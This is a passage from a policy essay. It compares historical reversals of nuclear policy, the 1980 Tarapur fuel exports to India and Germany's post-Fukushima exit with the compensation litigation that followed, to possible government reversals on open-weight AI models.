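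The legal dispute was about dates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) says the first application arrived in November 1977, while Carter gave September 1978. On either date, both applications came before the September 1979 filing cutoff, but neither shipment had left by March 1980. The State Department argued that the old rules still applied because the applicant had reasonably expected to ship in time. The commissioners thought this would exempt an export from the law no matter how long officials delayed it. In their view, Congress had meant the deadline to work like a "guillotine", a term they traced to 1977 testimony by Joseph Nye, a State Department official. The commission's lawyers pointed out that, after the act passed, Nye had also told Congress that a recipient had to place all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards within two years. The administration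 had since changed its reading of the act.

On 16 May 1980 the commissioners voted 4–0 that they could not make the findings the law required, and the absent fifth member would have agreed. They added that this was not a recommendation for or against the export. John Ahearne, the chairman, had supported the 1979 shipment because Morarji Desai, then India's prime minister, had turned away from nuclear explosions. Indira Gandhi, who had ordered the 1974 test, was now back in office and had not ruled out more tests.

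Another commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, noted that India had enough fuel to run Tarapur until the beginning of 1983, so a refusal would not have shut the station down soon. He was more worried about some 200 tons of American-supplied fuel that India held "hostage". That fuel contained more than a ton of plutonium, and India had made clear that it would feel free to reprocess it if American supplies stopped.

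Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, used the same fact to argue for the shipment. On 19 June he authorised 39,718 kilograms, the rounded sum of the two requests. He told Congress that a refusal would let India claim that the United States had broken its agreement and so freed India from its duty not to reprocess. He also argued that supplying the fuel would keep American controls and international safeguards in place at Tarapur. Apart from the contract, he said the United States needed better relations with India after the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Carter denied that he was setting a precedent, since he accepted the State Department's view of the dates.

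On 18 September the House voted 298–98 to block the shipment. Six days later the Senate rejected the resolution of disapproval by 48 votes to 46, according to both the State Department's *Editorial Note* and Voteview's *96th Congress > Senate > Vote 948* (1980). The export went ahead because only a vote by both houses could stop it. The resolution would have passed if two senators had changed sides. More than 20 had been wavering, and Carter had telephoned several of them from Air Force One. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

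### An old promise and a new rule

The Tarapur dispute shows that a signed agreement can defeat a later restriction, at least for a time. Eisenhower's speech, by then 27 years old, would have been a poor defence against the 1978 act, and Carter's message to Congress mentions neither Eisenhower nor the benefits of sharing nuclear technology. The speech mattered because it started a programme of laws, loans and contracts, and one of those contracts was still in force. The agreement on Tarapur came almost ten years after the speech.

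Carter's reasons also did not include American industry. The most influential beneficiary was a foreign government, and its strongest argument rested on the material it already had. The domestic resistance that policy feedback theory predicts may have influenced the drafting of the act, but there is little sign of it in the 1980 record.

A good deal of evidence also supports the reversal view. The 1974 test turned a majority of the House against supplying a country that the United States had courted for two decades, and the lopsided vote suggests few members felt bound by the old policy. The Senate came within two votes of doing the same. American fuel for Tarapur ended soon afterwards, with no new test and no new law. But the reversal was slow by the standards of open models, and even in the short term it achieved less than Congress had hoped. GAO found the act's early effect was limited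 because the government had not fully implemented it and other countries had not widely accepted it.

### Did Atoms for Peace spread the bomb?

Scholars disagree about how much peaceful nuclear help contributes to weapons. In a 2009 article, political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they faced military threats. He argued that reactors, materials and trained staff make it easier to attempt a bomb. Matthew Kroenig blames a narrower category, "sensitive" assistance, such as help with reprocessing or enrichment plants.

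Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes between 1954 and 2000 were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that a power programme adds technical ability, but also attracts foreign attention and makes sanctions more painful, because the country could lose its fuel supply.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counts all kinds of civil cooperation, including research and training, while Miller looks at power programmes. India had both a research reactor, which provided plutonium, and a power station, which gave Washington some influence over what India did next. It is hard to say what India would have done without American encouragement. Its nuclear programme predated Eisenhower's speech and France was already cooperating with it on reactors, so Atoms for Peace probably sped the programme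 up rather than creating it.

Supplying fuel gave exporters more influence over some reactors than others. Tarapur needed regular deliveries of enriched uranium, so the United States could bargain over each one. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India could mine and make into fuel itself, and once the heavy water was in place the reactor needed little more from its suppliers. It kept running until 2010, according to the National Security Archive. Canada could withhold later equipment and fuel, but it had no way to take back the reactor or what Indian engineers had learned from it.

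A published model is closer to CIRUS than to Tarapur, because its users don't have to go back to the developer for more weights. The closest equivalent to enriched uranium is advanced chips, but people can run a downloaded model for years on the chips they already have.

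## Germany's reversal on nuclear power after Fukushima

Germany changed its nuclear policy far faster than Congress had after India's test. In autumn 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition extended the lives of all 17 German reactors. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Merkel suspended that policy within three days, and parliament replaced it in less than five months. The accident hurt nobody in Germany and revealed no new fault in a German reactor, so this is the clearest case for the view that governments drop technology positions quickly.

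### The 2002 exit and the 2010 extension

Germany had already decided once to give up nuclear power. In 2001 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies on how much more electricity each reactor could produce, based on a working life of 32 years. Parliament wrote these allowances into law in April 2002. Companies could transfer an allowance from an old reactor to a newer one, and a reactor had to close once its allowance ran out. The law set no closing date (Federal Constitutional Court, *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, 2016).

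Merkel's Christian Democrats and their liberal partners, the FDP, formed a government in 2009 and wanted to keep the reactors running longer as a "bridging technology". On 28 October 2010 the Bundestag, the lower house, approved the extension by 308 votes to 289, according to World Nuclear News' *New nuclear policy voted through*. Reactors built before 1980 gained eight years and newer ones 14, an average of 12. The government also introduced a tax on nuclear fuel to recover part of the power companies' windfall.

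The extension, which took effect on 14 December, was a much firmer commitment than the American praise for open models. It was a law that gave four companies the right to generate another 1,804 terawatt-hours of electricity, nearly twice what remained of their 2002 allowances.

### From the accident to the new law

The tsunami hit Fukushima on Friday 11 March. Merkel met her ministers on Saturday and told reporters that evening that she still considered nuclear power justifiable as a bridge. She said that German reactors were safe and faced no such earthquakes or waves. But she argued that if a country with Japan's high standards could not prevent the accident, Germany could not simply carry on as before. Her statement appears in the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of a Hesse state parliament inquiry.

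Over the weekend the coalition's leaders agreed to suspend the extension. Guido Westerwelle, the foreign minister and FDP leader, announced the plan in a radio interview on Monday morning. On Tuesday Merkel and the premiers of the states with reactors agreed to shut down the seven reactors that had started up by 1980 for a three-month safety review, while the others kept running. The environment ministry used an existing section of the Atomic Energy Act, as the US Commerce Department would later use existing export powers against Anthropic. On 18 March Hesse ordered the power company RWE to shut down its Biblis A reactor at once and not to restart Biblis B, which was already off for maintenance.

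Hesse's own nuclear regulators had met on the Saturday, considered the earthquake and flood risks at Biblis, and concluded that they did not need to act. Merkel later told the inquiry that events in Japan were not directly transferable to Germany. She said she had changed her view of other accidents that she had always thought highly unlikely, such as a plane crashing into a reactor.

The cabinet agreed on a permanent exit on 30 May, and the Bundestag passed it on 30 June by 513 votes to 79, with eight abstentions. The Bundestag's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011) shows how little resistance remained, since seventy of the votes against came from the Left party, which wanted a faster exit. Only seven members of the governing parties voted no, eight months after their coalition had passed the extension. The upper house approved the law on 8 July, and it took effect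 on 6 August.

The seven oldest reactors and Krümmel, which had hardly run since a fire in 2007, closed permanently and immediately. The other nine received fixed closing dates, the last of them 31 December 2022, but the final three stayed open until 15 April 2023.

### Why the reversal was easy

The government could go back to an earlier policy, which had been the opposition's own. Merkel told the Hesse inquiry that, over the first weekend, she and her colleagues had checked how the old law would have affected each reactor. One, probably Neckarwestheim 1, would have had no allowance left. The opposition could hardly object to the return. "This phaseout is also our phaseout," the Social Democrats' leader, Sigmar Gabriel, said in the debate, according to The Local's *Parliament backs nuclear energy phaseout*. The 2011 law went further by fixing dates, but parliament did not have to decide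 from scratch whether Germany should give up nuclear power.

Public opinion also favoured reversal before the accident. Germans had campaigned against nuclear power since the 1970s, and UPI's *German MPs green light nuclear revival* (2010) reported large demonstrations in the weeks before the October vote. The Deutschlandmuseum's *The end of nuclear power* (2011) describes a "radical sea change in public opinion" after Fukushima, but polling suggests a smaller shift. In a Gallup International survey of 47 countries a few weeks after the accident, roughly a third of Germans said they had favoured nuclear power before it, and about a quarter still did. People may misremember their earlier views, but polls in 2010 had also found most Germans against the extension. The accident therefore enlarged an existing majority and made its opposition much more urgent.

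Elections made that majority hard to ignore. The Christian Democrats had governed Baden-Württemberg, a state with four reactors, since 1953, and it was due to vote on 27 March. According to leaked minutes, the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, told industry leaders on 14 March that the coming elections explained the suspension, though the industry federation said the minutes misquoted him. The Christian Democrats still lost the state, and the Greens, who had doubled their share of the vote, provided its new premier. The defeat gave Merkel a strong reason not to restore the extension in June.

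The extension was also too new for much to depend on it, since it was suspended only three months after it began. The power company E.ON said it had invested several hundred million euros in longer reactor lives after the 2010 decision, according to FluxEnergie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*, but the industry had not yet reorganised around 12 more years of operation. This fits Pierson's theory of increasing returns, but it also makes Germany a poor test of how a government would treat an endorsement that companies had relied on for a decade.

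The four companies had what policy feedback theory says a lobby needs, including money, organisation and a large benefit to defend, but they could not stop the law. One likely reason is that their customers had little cause to defend them, because a household would not notice if its electricity came from a coal plant or a wind farm instead of a nuclear plant. By contrast, the American companies that defended open models in July 2026 had the support of hundreds of business users.

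Reactors are also easy to control. Each one stands at a known site and needs a licence to keep running, so a government can order its operator to shut it down. In this respect a reactor resembles a closed model such as Fable 5 more than it resembles published weights.

### France and Britain after the same accident

Fukushima was a focusing event everywhere, but most countries with reactors kept them. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from 58 reactors, and its president, Nicolas Sarkozy, ordered safety tests and defended nuclear power. In the Gallup International survey, French support fell about as much as German support, but from roughly two-thirds to a little under 60 percent, so a majority still approved. Dependence on nuclear power does not seem enough to explain the difference, because Britain also kept its reactors, although they supplied less than a fifth of its electricity,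 compared with about a quarter in Germany. Britain's chief nuclear inspector reviewed the accident at the government's request and found no reason to curtail the country's reactors. In June 2011, a week before the Bundestag voted to leave nuclear power, British ministers confirmed eight sites as suitable for new plants. Britain had no exit law to return to, and its two largest parties both supported new reactors. The comparison suggests that Fukushima set off the German reversal, but that the old exit law, the majority opposed to nuclear power and the elections determined how the government responded.

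### What the companies could claim

RWE obeyed the emergency orders but sued on 1 April 2011. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled the orders unlawful because the state ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing, had relied on a section of the act that did not apply, and had acted disproportionately. The federal administrative court later upheld the ruling. By then the reactors had closed permanently under the August law, so RWE could only seek compensation.

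RWE claimed €235 million in damages. EnBW, another of the four companies, claimed €261 million, but a court dismissed its case because it had not challenged the shutdown immediately, according to DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim*. E.ON lost for the same reason. A company that obeys an emergency order without immediately challenging it may therefore lose its right to compensation even if the order was illegal.

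In the larger dispute, RWE, E.ON and Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the August law violated their property rights. They argued that it was irrational for parliament to extend the reactors' lives and then cancel the extension months later without any new evidence of danger. In December 2016 the court rejected this argument. It held that whether to accept a high-risk technology is a political decision, and that parliament may respond to an event that changes only the public's awareness of the risk.

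The judges did not let the government off entirely. They distinguished between what it had given the companies freely and what it had given them as part of a bargain:

| What the companies lost | Why they had it | Compensation agreed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,804 terawatt-hours added in 2010 | A political decision to prolong nuclear power | None |
| Parts of the 2002 allowances that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use | A settlement for accepting the first exit | €2,285 million |
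| Investments made between October 2010 and March 2011 | Reliance on the extension | €142.5 million |

The 2010 allowances had little protection because the companies had done nothing to earn them and had held them too briefly to plan around them. The 2002 allowances had more protection because the companies had received them in return for losing the right to run their reactors indefinitely. Investments made after the extension also deserved compensation. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), companies "were entitled to feel encouraged" to invest and did not have to expect parliament to change course before the next election.

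The Federal Constitutional Court gave parliament until June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament passed a compensation law that would take effect only once the European Commission had approved it or given binding confirmation that it did not need approval. The Commission's competition officials sent an informal letter, and the environment ministry treated that as enough. The court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) found that the compensation law had therefore never taken effect, and that it would not have been enough to correct the violation even if it had.

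In March 2021 the government and the four companies settled for about €2.43 billion, and the companies dropped their remaining cases, including an international arbitration. The government paid Vattenfall €1.425 billion and RWE €860 million for lost electricity, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, according to the environment ministry's summary of the terms, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*.

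Only about 6 percent of the total compensation was for the 2010 extension. At €33.22 per megawatt-hour, compensation for all 1,804 terawatt-hours of the cancelled extension would have been about €60 billion. This is a crude estimate, because the companies would have produced the electricity over many years and had to pay to generate it. But it shows how much it mattered that the judges distinguished between promises companies had given something in return for and those they had received for free. Germany paid far less for breaking the 2010 promise, which was free, than for breaking a much smaller one that was not. American courts apply different rules, but the 2025 endorsement of open models gave companies even less basis for compensation claims than the German extension did.

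The compensation was also small compared with the wider cost of closing the reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because extra coal burning polluted the air and shortened lives. The people who bore this cost had no contract with the state and no single event to complain about, so they put much less pressure on the government than the power companies did.

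### The attempt to reverse the exit

Germany had a strong reason to change course again in 2022, when Russia cut its gas deliveries after invading Ukraine and electricity became scarce and expensive just as the last three reactors were due to close. In November the Bundestag let them run until mid-April 2023 by 375 votes to 216, with 70 abstentions, according to the German solar energy society (DGS 2022). The Christian Democrats, whose government had passed the 2011 exit, voted against the extension because they wanted the reactors to run until at least the end of 2024.

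The government did not let the operators load new fuel, so the reactors could only use up what they had. By then the companies had been preparing to close them for more than a decade, and the 2021 settlement had reaffirmed the end date. The government had suspended the 2010 extension after three months, but when an energy crisis came 11 years into the exit, the government only delayed the closures by three and a half months.
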